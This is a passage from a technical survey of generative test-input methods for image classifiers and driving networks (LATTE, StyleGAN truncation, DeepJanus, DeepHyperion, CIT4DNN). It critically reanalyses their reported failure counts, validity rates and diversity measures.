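A generator trained on the same data as the tested network has the same gaps. If the training footage contains no flooded roads, neither network has learned what one looks like, and a search of the generator's latent space will not produce one. Kang and colleagues warn that their VAE was trained on only a small sample of the plausible pictures and may map the rest badly. A model like Flux was trained on many more, but RBT4DNN adjusts it with training pictures that meet the requirement's condition, and there are none if that condition never occurs in the data.

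A learned model may fail to generate rare cases even when its training data include them. Suppose that one training picture in 10,000 shows standing water, and that a VAE's reconstruction error on those pictures is ten times its error on the rest. Its average error is then only 0.09% higher than if it reconstructed them all equally well, so improving the rare ones would barely reduce the training loss. GANs have a related weakness called mode collapse, in which the generator learns to produce only some of the kinds of picture in the data, and the discriminator still fails to distinguish them from real ones. CIT4DNN picks unusual combinations of latent coordinates, but it can only test inputs that its decoder can generate.

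For this reason, a search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. The network may handle the rare case well, or the generator may never have produced it. A tester who has a few real pictures of the rare case can encode them and see whether the decoder reproduces the water or replaces it with dry asphalt. This check takes little effort, but it only works for conditions that somebody has thought of and photographed.

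## Choosing how far a test may move from the data

Most generators have a setting that controls how far a test can move from its seed or from the data. BayesWarp limits the part of a picture it may change, and a search in latent space can limit the size of its steps. The tester has to pick a value, usually without knowing where the failures are. Two studies from 2026 each varied one such setting, and their results give some idea of what a tester gains and loses by allowing more distance.

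### How LATTE moves a seed

LATTE, which Duan and colleagues published in June 2026, uses a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). Its decoder receives only vectors from a codebook, a fixed list of 512 vectors learned in training, whereas an ordinary VAE can decode any list of latent coordinates.

LATTE encodes the seed as $Z_{\text{seed}}$. It then picks another class at random, picks a random picture of that class as an anchor, and encodes it as $Z_{\text{anchor}}$. The line between the two has ten equal steps, so moving $E$ steps along it gives

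$$Z_{\text{mut}} = Z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{E}{10}\,\big(Z_{\text{anchor}} - Z_{\text{seed}}\big)$$

LATTE replaces each vector in the result with the nearest codebook entry and decodes the entries into a picture. Each pair of seed and anchor yields one test, so a seed with many anchors yields tests in many directions. LATTE doesn't use the tested network's output when it moves a seed, so it can make thousands of tests at once.

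Because latent vectors snap to the codebook, the picture does not change in proportion to $E$. Suppose one latent value is 0 in the seed and 1 in the anchor, and the codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1. The value snaps back to 0 at steps 1 and 2, and to 0.5 at steps 3, 4 and 5. A real picture has many latent vectors, which switch codebook entries at different steps. The codebook also constrains only the individual pieces, so familiar pieces can still form a combination that never occurs in the data.

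### LATTE compared with Sinvad and Mimicry

Duan and colleagues compared LATTE at step 3 with Sinvad and Mimicry, which also search a latent space. Each tool started from 100 correctly classified seeds, and any change in the prediction counted as a failure. The researchers extracted features from each seed and test with DINOv2, a separate network pretrained on pictures. They measured distance as semantic drift, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, so identical pictures have a drift of 0.

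| Result | Sinvad | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, LeNet-5 on MNIST | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| Failures, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| Failures, ResNet50 on ImageNet | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |
| Average drift, MNIST | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| Average drift, CIFAR-10 | 0.124 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| Average drift, ImageNet | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.066 |

LATTE found the most failures on all six networks and had the lowest drift on all three datasets. It was also the fastest, taking 8 to 10 seconds per 10,000 tests on the small pictures, compared with about 40 seconds for Mimicry. The paper describes the budget both as 10,000 tests per seed and as 10,000 in total, so the failure rate on LeNet-5 could be as high as 29% or as low as 0.3%.

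On MNIST, the difference in average drift between LATTE's and Sinvad's tests is small compared with the variation among each method's tests, which has a standard deviation of just over 0.05. If drift is normally distributed for both methods, a random Sinvad test is closer to its seed than a random LATTE test nearly 40% of the time.

The result also depends on the step. At step 5, LATTE's average drift on MNIST is about 0.29, almost twice Mimicry's. Duan and colleagues ran each tool with its own generative model and usual settings, and they describe the results as a comparison of whole pipelines. Finding out which search is better would require running each tool at several settings and comparing the failures at equal drift.

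### Failures level off while drift keeps rising

Duan and colleagues then varied $E$ from 1 to 5. On all six networks, the number of failures rose until it began to level off around step 3 or 4, while drift kept rising. On MNIST, drift rose from 0.112 at step 3 to about 0.29 at step 5, and on ImageNet from 0.066 to just under 0.18. They chose step 3 as the default because further steps added a lot of drift and few failures.

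The heights of these curves are less reliable than their shape. LeNet-5 has 2,875 failures in the main comparison but over 4,300 in the description of the sweep, at the same step and with the same number of seeds. The figures for ResNet50 agree (6,284 and over 6,100). The levelling-off is still believable because it appears on six networks, but the LeNet-5 counts are too inconsistent for any finer calculation.

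Nobody checked how many of LATTE's tests kept their labels, and Duan and colleagues say that a changed prediction is a sign of instability, not a definite error. Let $F(E)$ be the number of changed predictions at step $E$ and $s(E)$ the share of them that people would confirm as failures. The tester wants a high value of

$$C(E) = F(E)\,s(E)$$

As the picture approaches another class, $s(E)$ will probably fall. If $F$ rises by 5% from step 3 to step 4 while $s$ falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the number of confirmed failures drops by 10%. The step with the most confirmed failures could therefore come before raw failures level off.

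Another MNIST result makes this more likely. LATTE's tests had higher predictive entropy than those of the other two tools, meaning that the network spread its probability more evenly over the classes. People may also be undecided about a picture halfway between an 8 and a 9, as they were about many of Mimicry's digits.

The sweep also lacks a step 0, at which LATTE would encode a seed and decode it without moving it. A VQ-VAE doesn't reproduce images perfectly, so reconstruction alone may change some predictions. Running step 0 would take little compute and show how many predictions change this way.

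### Pulling pictures towards the average

Latent truncation controls the distance from the centre of the data instead of the distance from a seed. StyleGAN, the generative model behind Mimicry, turns random numbers into a latent vector $w$ and then into a picture. Averaging $w$ over many random inputs gives a central vector $\bar{w}$, and truncation moves each vector towards it:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1$$

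Truncation with $\psi = 1$ leaves the vector unchanged. With $\psi = 0.6$, the vector keeps 60% of its distance from the average, and the distance between any two vectors shrinks by the same factor. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, uses truncation because the generator learns rare kinds of images badly. Truncation improves average image quality but loses some variation.

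The earlier brightness example shows how truncation can make failures harder for a tester to find. The average brightness is 0, so a $\psi$ of 0.6 multiplies every brightness by 0.6. A scene then reaches the dark failure region below $-3.5$ only if it started below $-5.83$, and the probability drops from about 2 in 10,000 to about 3 in a billion. The probability of the bright region above 2 falls from 2.3% to 0.04%, whereas the earlier limits of $-3$ and 3 kept most of that region. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) notes that this kind of truncation moves every latent vector, while rejecting outliers leaves the rest unchanged.

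*Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) found that, in a model trained on many kinds of painting, the overall average was a poor image, so moving towards it made the results worse. Using a separate average for each kind, such as flower paintings, solved the problem.

### What truncation did to the tests

In February 2026, *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* reported the effects of varying $\psi$. The researchers generated starting pictures, truncated them, and mixed in the latent vector of a rival class. They used a binary search to find the smallest amount of mixing that changed the network's prediction. They kept a test only if two automatic measures rated it very similar to its truncated starting picture, and collected 25 tests per setting.

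Two assessors then judged whether each picture was a valid example of its original class, without knowing which setting had produced it. Since the network had changed its prediction on all the pictures, each accepted picture is a confirmed failure. However, the assessors knew the original class, which may have made them more likely to see it in the picture.

The table gives the results for MNIST. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between pairs of accepted pictures. LPIPS compares pictures using a pretrained network's features.

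| $\psi$ | Seeds sampled | Accepted, of 25 | Diversity | Published fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 504 | 11 | 0.194 | 2.18% |
| 0.9 | 518 | 12 | 0.224 | 2.31% |
| 0.8 | 461 | 16 | 0.215 | 3.47% |
| 0.7 | 549 | 14 | 0.190 | 2.55% |
| 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.39% |
| 0.5 | 448 | 17 | 0.143 | 3.79% |

Lowering $\psi$ from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the number of accepted pictures from 11 to 20 and reduced diversity by 22%. The fault rate doubled, but this largely reflects the same rise in accepted pictures, so it adds little evidence that truncation also improved the power to find faults. The paper defines the fault rate as the share of accepted pictures that the network gets wrong, which would be 100% here, but the published rates are the accepted pictures divided by the seeds sampled: $11/504 = 2.18\%$ and $20/455 = 4.40\%$. The same division reproduces the fault rate in all 24 rows of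 the paper's results, apart from rounding.

Writing $V$ for the accepted pictures and $S$ for the seeds, the fault rate splits into two parts:

$$\frac{V}{S} = \frac{25}{S} \times \frac{V}{25}$$

The first part measures how easily the search finds a picture that changes the prediction and passes the automatic filters. On MNIST, it rose by only 11% as $\psi$ fell from 1.0 to 0.6. The second part, the acceptance rate, rose by 82%, so nearly all of the improvement in the fault rate comes from the improvement in validity and is not a separate gain. On CIFAR-10, the fault rate rose from 4.72% without truncation to 13.5% at $\psi = 0.5$, mostly because the search needed 118 seeds instead of 275.

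The fall in diversity is uncertain. Diversity fell by only 0.042 between $\psi = 1.0$ and $\psi = 0.6$, and it rose by 0.030 at $\psi = 0.9$, although truncation should reduce it. That rise is probably chance, since each average covers only 11 or 12 pictures. Average distance also doesn't measure the number of failure modes, so twenty slightly more similar pictures may well expose more weaknesses than eleven more varied ones.

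### What 25 pictures per setting can establish

The 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate is about 24% to 65% when 11 of 25 pictures are accepted, and about 59% to 93% when 20 of 25 are. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.02 that a gap at least this large would occur if the true rates were equal.

However, 0.6 stands out only because it did best. Correcting for the five comparisons against no truncation raises the probability to about 0.09. A trend test across all six settings avoids this problem and gives about 0.01. These calculations treat the pictures as independent, which is only roughly true because the researchers reused seeds across settings. Still, the MNIST results are fairly good evidence that more truncation made the tests more valid.

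They are much weaker evidence for 0.6 in particular. The difference between 20 accepted pictures at 0.6 and 17 at 0.5 would arise by chance about half the time. If the true rates were 80% and 68%, a tester would need about 200 pictures per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The other datasets add little evidence. On Fashion-MNIST, people accepted 23 of the 25 pictures generated without truncation, so there was hardly any room to improve. On CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17 at $\psi = 0.6$, but the trend over all six settings could easily be due to chance.

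### A separate setting for each seed

The truncation study also included an adaptive setting, which lowers $\psi$ for each seed from 1.0 towards 0.5 until the starting picture is good enough to use. Seeds that already work at 1.0 keep their variety, and others may become usable at a lower $\psi$.

| Data | Setting | Seeds sampled | Accepted, of 25 | Seeds per accepted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
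| MNIST | $\psi = 1.0$ | 504 | 11 | 45.8 |
| MNIST | $\psi = 0.6$ | 455 | 20 | 22.8 |
| MNIST | Adaptive | 161 | 15 | 10.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | $\psi = 1.0$ | 431 | 23 | 18.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | $\psi = 0.6$ | 392 | 24 | 16.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adaptive | 169 | 22 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\psi = 1.0$ | 275 | 13 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\psi = 0.6$ | 158 | 17 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 255 | 13 | 19.6 |

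On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the adaptive setting needed less than half as many seeds per accepted picture as $\psi = 0.6$. Twelve of its 15 accepted MNIST pictures came from seeds it had rescued, and their diversity was the highest of any setting, at 0.252. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive setting was barely better than no truncation and much worse than a fixed $\psi = 0.6$.

The researchers describe seeds per accepted picture as a measure of human effort, but people never look at the seeds, only at the pictures, and they judged 25 of those at every setting. On MNIST they judged 1.25 pictures for each one they accepted at $\psi = 0.6$, and 1.67 with the adaptive setting. The adaptive setting used fewer seeds but more of people's time, which is a poor trade if labelling takes most of the effort.

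Truncation can also expose failures without mixing in a rival class. In a separate experiment, the researchers lowered $\psi$ until the network's prediction changed. On Fashion-MNIST this produced 25 changed predictions from only 93 seeds, and people accepted all 25 pictures. Moving a test closer to the average does not always make it easier. The network gave one MNIST picture the intended label at $\psi = 1.0$, where it was unrecognisable, but got it wrong at 0.55, where it had become readable.

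### Why a limit from one study may not suit another

People's judgments can set a limit directly. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether they contained a car. They used eight kinds of alteration, with 1,000 altered photographs for each kind and five answers per photograph. They scored the visual change in each photograph from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1, and looked for the level at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals.

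On ImageNet photographs, that level was 0.48 for random colour changes and 0.98 for blur. For JPEG compression, it was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10's much smaller pictures. A single limit of 0.9 for ImageNet would therefore admit colour changes that mislead people and exclude blur that doesn't. These limits apply to quick decisions between two answers, and might be quite different for someone with more time or more classes to tell apart. Ghobari and colleagues likewise warn that a threshold on a single measure may not carry over to another dataset.

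*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* describes a similar sweep for its generator, HyNeA, varying the learning rate, which controls how much each round of the search can change the picture. Very low rates took up to 20 minutes per test and hardly improved the pictures, while high rates were fast but made them visibly worse. The researchers recommend rates in between, where the time has levelled off and quality is still good. Over the settings they tried, FID had a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings of realism, so it can help narrow the range before anyone labels a picture. People still need to label the pictures, because a realistic one may no longer match its label.

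### A procedure for choosing a limit

A tester can run a small sweep on their own network and data. The sweep should start at zero and continue until the pictures are clearly too far from their seeds. Using the same seeds at every setting keeps the comparison fair.

It also helps to record how far each test actually moved. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) does this for altered maths problems. If the target is severity level 3 but the text has changed only enough for level 2, the test counts as level 2. Recording the distance is also useful for LATTE, because its codebook can cause two tests made at the same step to end up at different distances.

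The next step is to label a random sample of the pictures from each setting whose predictions changed. The labellers should see the pictures in mixed order, without the setting, the seed's label or the network's prediction, and should say what each picture shows or that they can't tell. A failure is confirmed if their confident label differs from the network's prediction. This includes cases where a 5 has turned into a clear 6 and the network predicts a 1.

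Finally, the tester puts confirmed failures that appear to be the same mistake into one group, and plots the number of groups found per hour of labelling against the setting. Labelling time is a good unit because it is often the scarcest resource. LATTE, for example, can make 24,000 MNIST tests in about 20 seconds. With a slow generator such as HyNeA, the tester should count machine time too.

The figures in this example are invented. A tester spends one hour labelling at each of five steps. Clear pictures take 15 seconds each, and ambiguous ones take longer because more people have to look at them. These times are plausible, since in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), collecting 11 quick answers about an object took 16.5 to 21.1 seconds in total.

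| Step | Changed predictions per 10,000 tests | Pictures labelled in one hour | Confirmed failures | Distinct confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 240 | 228 | 6 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 240 | 204 | 14 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 200 | 130 | 19 |
| 4 | 3,300 | 150 | 60 | 16 |
| 5 | 3,600 | 120 | 22 | 9 |

Step 3 gives the most distinct failures per hour. Step 5 changes the most predictions, but people confirm fewer than one in five of these changes as failures. Step 1 gives the most confirmed failures, most of which repeat the same six mistakes.

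The lead of 19 over 16 could easily be due to chance. The tester can check this by splitting the seeds in half and seeing whether step 3 leads in both halves. The tester should also use new seeds to estimate how many failures the chosen step will produce, because the highest of five noisy counts tends to be an overestimate.

The tester may want to use more than one step. Suppose an hour at step 3 finds 19 distinct failures, and a second hour there would find only 4 new ones. Suppose also that an hour at step 4 finds 16, including 6 that never appeared at step 3. Then one hour at each step finds 25 distinct failures, while two hours at step 3 find 23.

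## Searching for different failures and counting them

A tester who has chosen a limit on distance still has to keep the search from using all its tests on one weakness. In the brightness example, a random search will almost always find failure region A before the much rarer region B, and a search that rewards only failure will then tend to stay in A. Many such searches keep a population of inputs, copy the ones with the best scores and change the copies slightly. A slightly changed copy of a failing input usually still fails, so it also scores well. If the best input and its descendants each leave two copies per round, the descendants can fill a population of 100 within seven rounds. A new kind of failure scores no better than another near-copy, so the scoring does nothing to steer the search out of A.

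### Rewarding distance along the boundary

DeepJanus, the generator that bends the outlines of digits, gives inputs higher scores the more they differ from those it has already found. Riccio and Tonella (2020) report in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* that in preliminary runs without this reward, the search tended to get stuck and covered only a tiny part of the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour.

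DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar inputs, $m_1$ and $m_2$, where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. For a digit, let $e(m)$ be the probability the network gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. This is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. DeepJanus tries to raise $f_1$ and lower $f_2$:

$$f_1 = \min_{y \in A} d(x, y) - k\,d(m_1, m_2), \qquad f_2 = \begin{cases} e(m_1)\,e(m_2) & \text{if this is positive} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

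Here $x$ is the pair, $A$ is an archive of boundary pairs found so far, $d$ is a distance and $k$ is a weight. The first part of $f_1$ rewards a pair for being far from its nearest neighbour in the archive, and the second rewards its two members for being close together. The other score, $f_2$, is lowest when one member passes and the other fails.

DeepJanus adds a new boundary pair to its archive if the pair is further than a set threshold from every pair already there. Otherwise, it compares the new pair with its nearest neighbour and keeps the one whose members are more alike. This stops the archive from filling up with near-copies, but the archive's size depends partly on the threshold, so the number of pairs is not a count of weaknesses.

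DeepJanus keeps its inputs plausible by moving the control points of smooth curves instead of changing pixels. It also represents roads in a driving simulator as smooth curves, and rejects any road that crosses itself or leaves a fixed area. But neither score limits the distance from the seed, which may help explain why so few of its house-number images kept their labels in the human ratings described earlier.

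Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of a steering network, a weaker one trained on a single wavy road and a stronger one trained on 30 varied roads. They checked the failing roads against an American highway guideline, which recommends a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. Of the weaker network's 229 failing roads, 56 met the guideline, compared with only 1 of the stronger network's 142. A tester can use a varied set of boundary cases to see whether failures begin on ordinary roads or only on extreme ones. The guideline is strict, though, since streets and car parks can have tighter bends than a highway.

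On digits, Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, which changes pixels. DeepJanus's failures were further from a standard printed digit than DLFuzz's, and their average distance was slightly larger for an accurate network than for a poor one (10.60 against 10.33). DLFuzz showed no reliable difference between the networks. The comparison changes both how digits are drawn and the reward for variety, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward. The best evidence for that effect comes from the preliminary runs, for which the paper gives no figures.

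### Keeping the worst case in each cell of a grid

DeepJanus spreads its failures out but doesn't describe how they differ. In *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021), the tester chooses the relevant features in advance, such as the boldness and slant of a digit, and each feature becomes one axis of a grid. The generator then searches for the input in each cell that fails most clearly or comes closest to failing.

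DeepHyperion uses a search method called MAP-Elites. After placing some varied seeds in the grid, it picks a filled cell at random, makes a small change to that cell's input, and measures the features of the result to find its cell. If that cell is empty, the new input fills it. Otherwise, the new input replaces the old one only if it scores worse on $e(m)$ or, for a car, brings the car closer to leaving its lane. A near-copy of a failure usually lands in the same cell as the original, so it may replace the original but doesn't increase the number of filled cells. Because DeepHyperion picks cells at random, it also changes inputs that are far from failing, which may produce something new.

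The features have to be measurable, so three of the researchers rated 630 digits for boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation, then looked for formulas that matched the ratings. The number of light pixels correlated at 0.67 with the boldness ratings, and a measure of the gaps between strokes correlated at 0.90 with the discontinuity ratings. The best formula for smoothness reached only 0.05, so they dropped that feature. Sharp angles may still cause failures, but this grid cannot show this directly.

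DeepHyperion uses the same stroke and road models as DeepJanus. In one-hour runs starting from handwritten 5s, it found failures in more than 100 cells of its grid of feature values for every pair of features. With slant and boldness as the axes, it found failures in over 250 more cells than the next best tool. It found 7,292 failures on average, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. The final grid had at most 625 cells (25 by 25), so DeepHyperion found an average of at least 11 failures per cell.

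The number of failing cells depends on the grid. With five intervals per axis, the same failures could occupy at most 25 cells. DeepHyperion was also designed to increase the number of failing cells, while the other tools had no information about the axes. DeepJanus's total is low partly because its archive discards similar pairs. The results are good evidence that DeepHyperion covers the chosen features well, but weaker evidence that it finds more underlying weaknesses.

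The grid's main advantage is that a developer can read it and see, for example, that thin digits leaning to the left were very likely to fail. Zohdinasab and colleagues highlight a cell if more than 80% of its inputs failed and the lower end of the confidence interval is above 65%. With a 95% interval, a cell needs at least eight inputs to qualify, even if all of them fail. But many inputs in a cell may descend from the same failing input, so the share that fails could be much higher than it would be for independently written digits with the same features.

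Some of the failures may also be invalid. Zohdinasab and colleagues note that bold 5s are hard to recognise when part of the figure closes into a circle, and that people could read them as 6 or 9. In the driving grid, a developer can learn little about the cause of failure from one of the clearest failure regions. It contains roads on which the car drives close to the edge of its lane and often changes its steering, and driving near the edge is almost the same as the failure itself. A grid based on the number of turns and the sharpest bend would be more useful for planning tests, but it contained no region with a high probability of failure.

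### Covering combinations of latent factors

Choosing features by hand is difficult for photographs, where hundreds of features could matter. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses the latent coordinates of a VAE instead. In the paper's example, a VAE trained on simple black-and-white shapes learned six coordinates. Five controlled horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth had no visible effect.

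Input distribution coverage measures how many combinations of these factors a set of tests includes. It first removes inputs that a separate detector considers too unlike the training data, so that noise cannot raise the score. It then encodes the remaining tests and divides each useful coordinate of the encoding into intervals of equal probability. The score is the share of possible interval combinations that appear in at least one test. Dola and colleagues report that sets with higher coverage tended to contain more failures. The measure depends on the detector, which may make the same mistakes as the validity checks discussed earlier.

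A VAE with nine coordinates, each divided into 20 intervals, has $20^9$, or 512 billion, combinations, which is too many to test. Software testers often cover every combination of settings for each pair or triple of factors instead. For example, three factors with a low and a high setting have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings: low-low-low, low-high-high, high-low-high and high-high-low.

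*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) turned this measure into a test generator. For MNIST, it covers every combination of intervals for any three of the nine coordinates. There are 84 ways to choose the three coordinates, each with $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations of intervals, for a total of 672,000. One test covers 84 of these, so at least 8,000 tests are necessary if all the combinations are possible. CIT4DNN needed 14,658. For each test, it draws a point from the specified intervals and decodes it into a picture. The tests could still miss a failure that occurs only when four coordinates fall in particular intervals.

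### Whether rare inputs failed more often

CIT4DNN can also restrict its tests to rare inputs, defined by their distance from the centre of the latent space. For a random point $z$ with $k$ standard normal coordinates, this distance, $\lVert z \rVert$, follows a chi distribution. With nine coordinates, the middle 99% of points lie between about 1.3 and 4.9 units from the centre. The rarest region in the experiments consists of two shells, one from about 0.4 to 0.7 units and the other from about 6.0 to 6.8, which together contain about 1 in 10,000 random points.

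A rare input in this sense can therefore have extreme coordinates or be unusually close to average in all of them. When a point drawn for a test falls outside the shell, CIT4DNN uses a constraint solver to find one that satisfies both the intervals and the limits on distance. Drawing points at random and keeping only the rare ones would take about 160 million draws to produce the 16,073 rare tests used for MNIST.

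The table gives the average results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

| Share of random points in the region | MNIST tests | MNIST failures | Fashion-MNIST tests | Fashion-MNIST failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14,658 | 768 (5.2%) | 17,777 | 4,341 (24.4%) |
| About 1 in 100 | 15,825 | 1,792 (11.3%) | 18,227 | 4,659 (25.6%) |
| About 1 in 10,000 | 16,073 | 3,145 (19.6%) | 18,366 | 4,953 (27.0%) |

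The failure rate almost quadrupled on MNIST but hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST. This gives some support to the argument in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) that CIT4DNN may miss a model's weaknesses because it targets rare inputs instead.

A failure here means that two networks disagreed about a picture, and some of these pictures are probably ones that nobody could label. The two Fashion-MNIST classifiers were 93.6% and 92.3% accurate on real test pictures. They can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 14.2% of real pictures. They disagreed on 24.4% of CIT4DNN's ordinary tests. The MNIST classifiers disagreed on 5.2% of the ordinary tests, while their limit on real pictures is 2.4%. So even the ordinary tests are harder or less clear than real pictures.

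Dola and colleagues checked realism with FID, two related measures and their own inspection, but only for the ordinary region. If pictures become less readable in the rarest region, that could explain some or all of the rise in disagreement on MNIST. The experiment shows that two digit classifiers disagree more often on rare latent points, but not that they make more mistakes on rare, readable digits.

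Dola and colleagues compared the variety of tests from CIT4DNN and DeepHyperion-CS, a later version of DeepHyperion, by placing them on the same grids of digit features. CIT4DNN's ordinary and rare tests together filled more cells, even though CIT4DNN had no information about those features and ran for less than two minutes, compared with an hour for DeepHyperion-CS. However, the comparison counts every cell that contains a test, whether or not the test exposed a failure.

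### What different counts measure

Each of these tools has its own measure of variety, and the measures can rank the same sets of failures differently. The simplest measure is the number of distinct wrong labels, which *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* reported for BayesWarp. BayesWarp targets one wrong class after another, so it could score well on this measure even if every failure had the same cause. Counting pairs of correct and wrong labels also distinguishes a 5 read as a 6 from an 8 read as a 6, but the two counts are the same if all the seeds are 5s.

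Other measures compare the images themselves. With pixel distance, a digit can count as new just because it has shifted slightly to the left. Distance between features from a pretrained network is less sensitive to such shifts, but it can still be large because of differences unrelated to the failure. Another approach is to group similar failures and count the groups.

Suppose a network misreads 5s with very faint strokes and 5s with very heavy strokes, for two unrelated reasons. Each picture has a stroke weight and a slant, measured on scales where 0 is typical. The first set of four failures contains faint 5s with weight $-3$ and slants of $-6$, $-2$, 2 and 6, which the network reads as 1, 3, 7 and 9 respectively. The second set contains two faint 5s with weight $-3$ and two heavy 5s with weight 3. Each pair has one picture with a slant of 0 and one with a slant of 1, and the network reads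 all four as 6.

| Measure | Four faint 5s | Two faint and two heavy 5s |
|---|---|---|
| Actual causes | 1 | 2 |
| Distinct wrong labels | 4 | 1 |
| Pairs of confused classes | 4 | 1 |
| Average distance between pictures | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Clusters, joining pictures less than 3 apart | 4 | 2 |

The faint set scores as more varied on every measure, although its failures have only one cause. Clustering gives the right answer for the mixed set but splits the faint 5s into four groups, because they vary so much in slant, which doesn't affect why they fail. A joining distance of 5 would give the right answer for both sets, but a distance of 7 would merge the two causes in the mixed set. A tester who doesn't know the causes can't tell which distance to use.

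### Whether diversity predicts the number of faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether a diverse set of ordinary pictures exposes more distinct faults, using clusters of failures as a stand-in for faults. They collected the misclassified pictures from the training and test sets of six combinations of network and image collection. They used VGG-16, a network pretrained on photographs, to convert each picture into 512 features, then added the correct label and the wrong prediction. They compressed the result with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar pictures close together. Finally, they used HDBSCAN to find dense groups and set aside pictures that did not belong to any.

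For one MNIST network, clustering reduced 9,270 failures to 85 clusters. The other five combinations of dataset and network had between 137 and 187. Ten classes allow only 90 pairs of correct and wrong labels, so in those five cases some pair must appear in more than one cluster. The number of clusters depends on the settings of UMAP and HDBSCAN. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 configurations for each combination and chose among them using visual checks and two scores for how well the clusters were separated.

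The measure of diversity that worked best was geometric diversity. If each row of the matrix $V$ contains the features of one picture in a test set $S$, then

$$G(S) = \det\big(V V^{\mathsf T}\big)$$

This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two feature vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, it equals $\sin^2\theta$, which is 1 at a right angle, 0.03 at 10 degrees and 0 for duplicates. A set can't contain more pictures than there are features, because its volume would then be zero.

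For each of the six combinations, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures. They calculated the rank correlation between the diversity of a set and the number of fault clusters represented in it. Geometric diversity correlated significantly and positively with that number in all 30 settings, with coefficients typically between 0.25 and 0.39. A simpler measure, based on the standard deviation of each feature, did so in 10 of the 30. Seven measures of coverage inside the network, including neuron coverage, did so in only 18 of 210 comparisons, where about five would be expected by chance.

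This agrees with the earlier evidence against neuron coverage, and because the pictures are natural, the results don't depend on an attack or a generator. But a correlation of 0.3 is weak and explains only about 9% of the variation in rank, so a tester comparing two sets of the same size would often find more faults in the less diverse one.

The comparison also favours geometric diversity, because it uses the same VGG-16 features to measure diversity and to do most of the clustering. Pictures spread widely over those features should fall into more clusters, whatever caused the failures. To check a related problem, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test pictures, including the correctly classified ones, and found that sets covering more of these clusters did not cover more fault clusters. That is somewhat reassuring, but they checked only two networks and did not repeat the main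 comparison with features from a different pretrained network.

The consistency of the result is also surprising. If the true correlation were about 0.31 in every setting, 60 test sets would give a significant result only about two times in three, so we would expect about 20 significant results out of 30. This estimate is rough because the settings share some data, but a tester should still want to see the experiment repeated before relying on the result.

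### How far a cluster can be trusted as a cause

If all the failures in a cluster have one cause, training the network on some of them should correct the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on the ten largest clusters from each of two CIFAR-10 networks. They added 85% of a cluster's pictures to the original training data, retrained the network and checked it on the remaining 15%. They repeated this five times for each cluster.

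| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on the other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 65% | 28% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |

The 65% is the average of the ten published results, although the paper gives 66.64%. Before retraining, accuracy was zero on every cluster because the clusters contained only misclassified pictures. The large gap between the columns is evidence that pictures in the same cluster share something that affects how the network classifies them.

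The failures in a cluster may have only their labels in common. Suppose one cluster contains cats that the network mistook for dogs. Adding them to the training data teaches the network to answer "cat" more often, which could correct many other cats it mistook for dogs, whether the cause was poor lighting or an unusual pose. The researchers could have tested for this by comparing each cluster with others that have the same correct and wrong labels, but the published average for "other clusters" mixes all the labels together.

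The improvement of 28% to 30% on other clusters is also hard to interpret. Repairing one fault may partly repair related ones, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest, but a network retrained on the same data usually makes somewhat different mistakes, so some of its old errors would disappear anyway. Retraining without any added failures would show how many errors disappear for that reason.

The test also covered only large clusters. ResNet20 had 3,575 failures in 177 clusters, or about 20 per cluster, so 15% of an average cluster is three pictures, too few for a useful test. Clusters therefore seem good enough for comparing two test sets from the same network or deciding which failures to look at first, but they are much less reliable for counting the network's faults.

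A tester can check a cluster more directly by looking at its pictures, writing down a suspected cause and changing only that. If a cluster of misread 5s seems to fail because of faint strokes, the tester can darken the strokes without changing the shape and see whether the predictions become correct. Fading the strokes of 5s that the network reads correctly should produce the same failure. If both changes work on pictures that were not used to form the cluster, the tester has good evidence of a cause and a description that developers can use.

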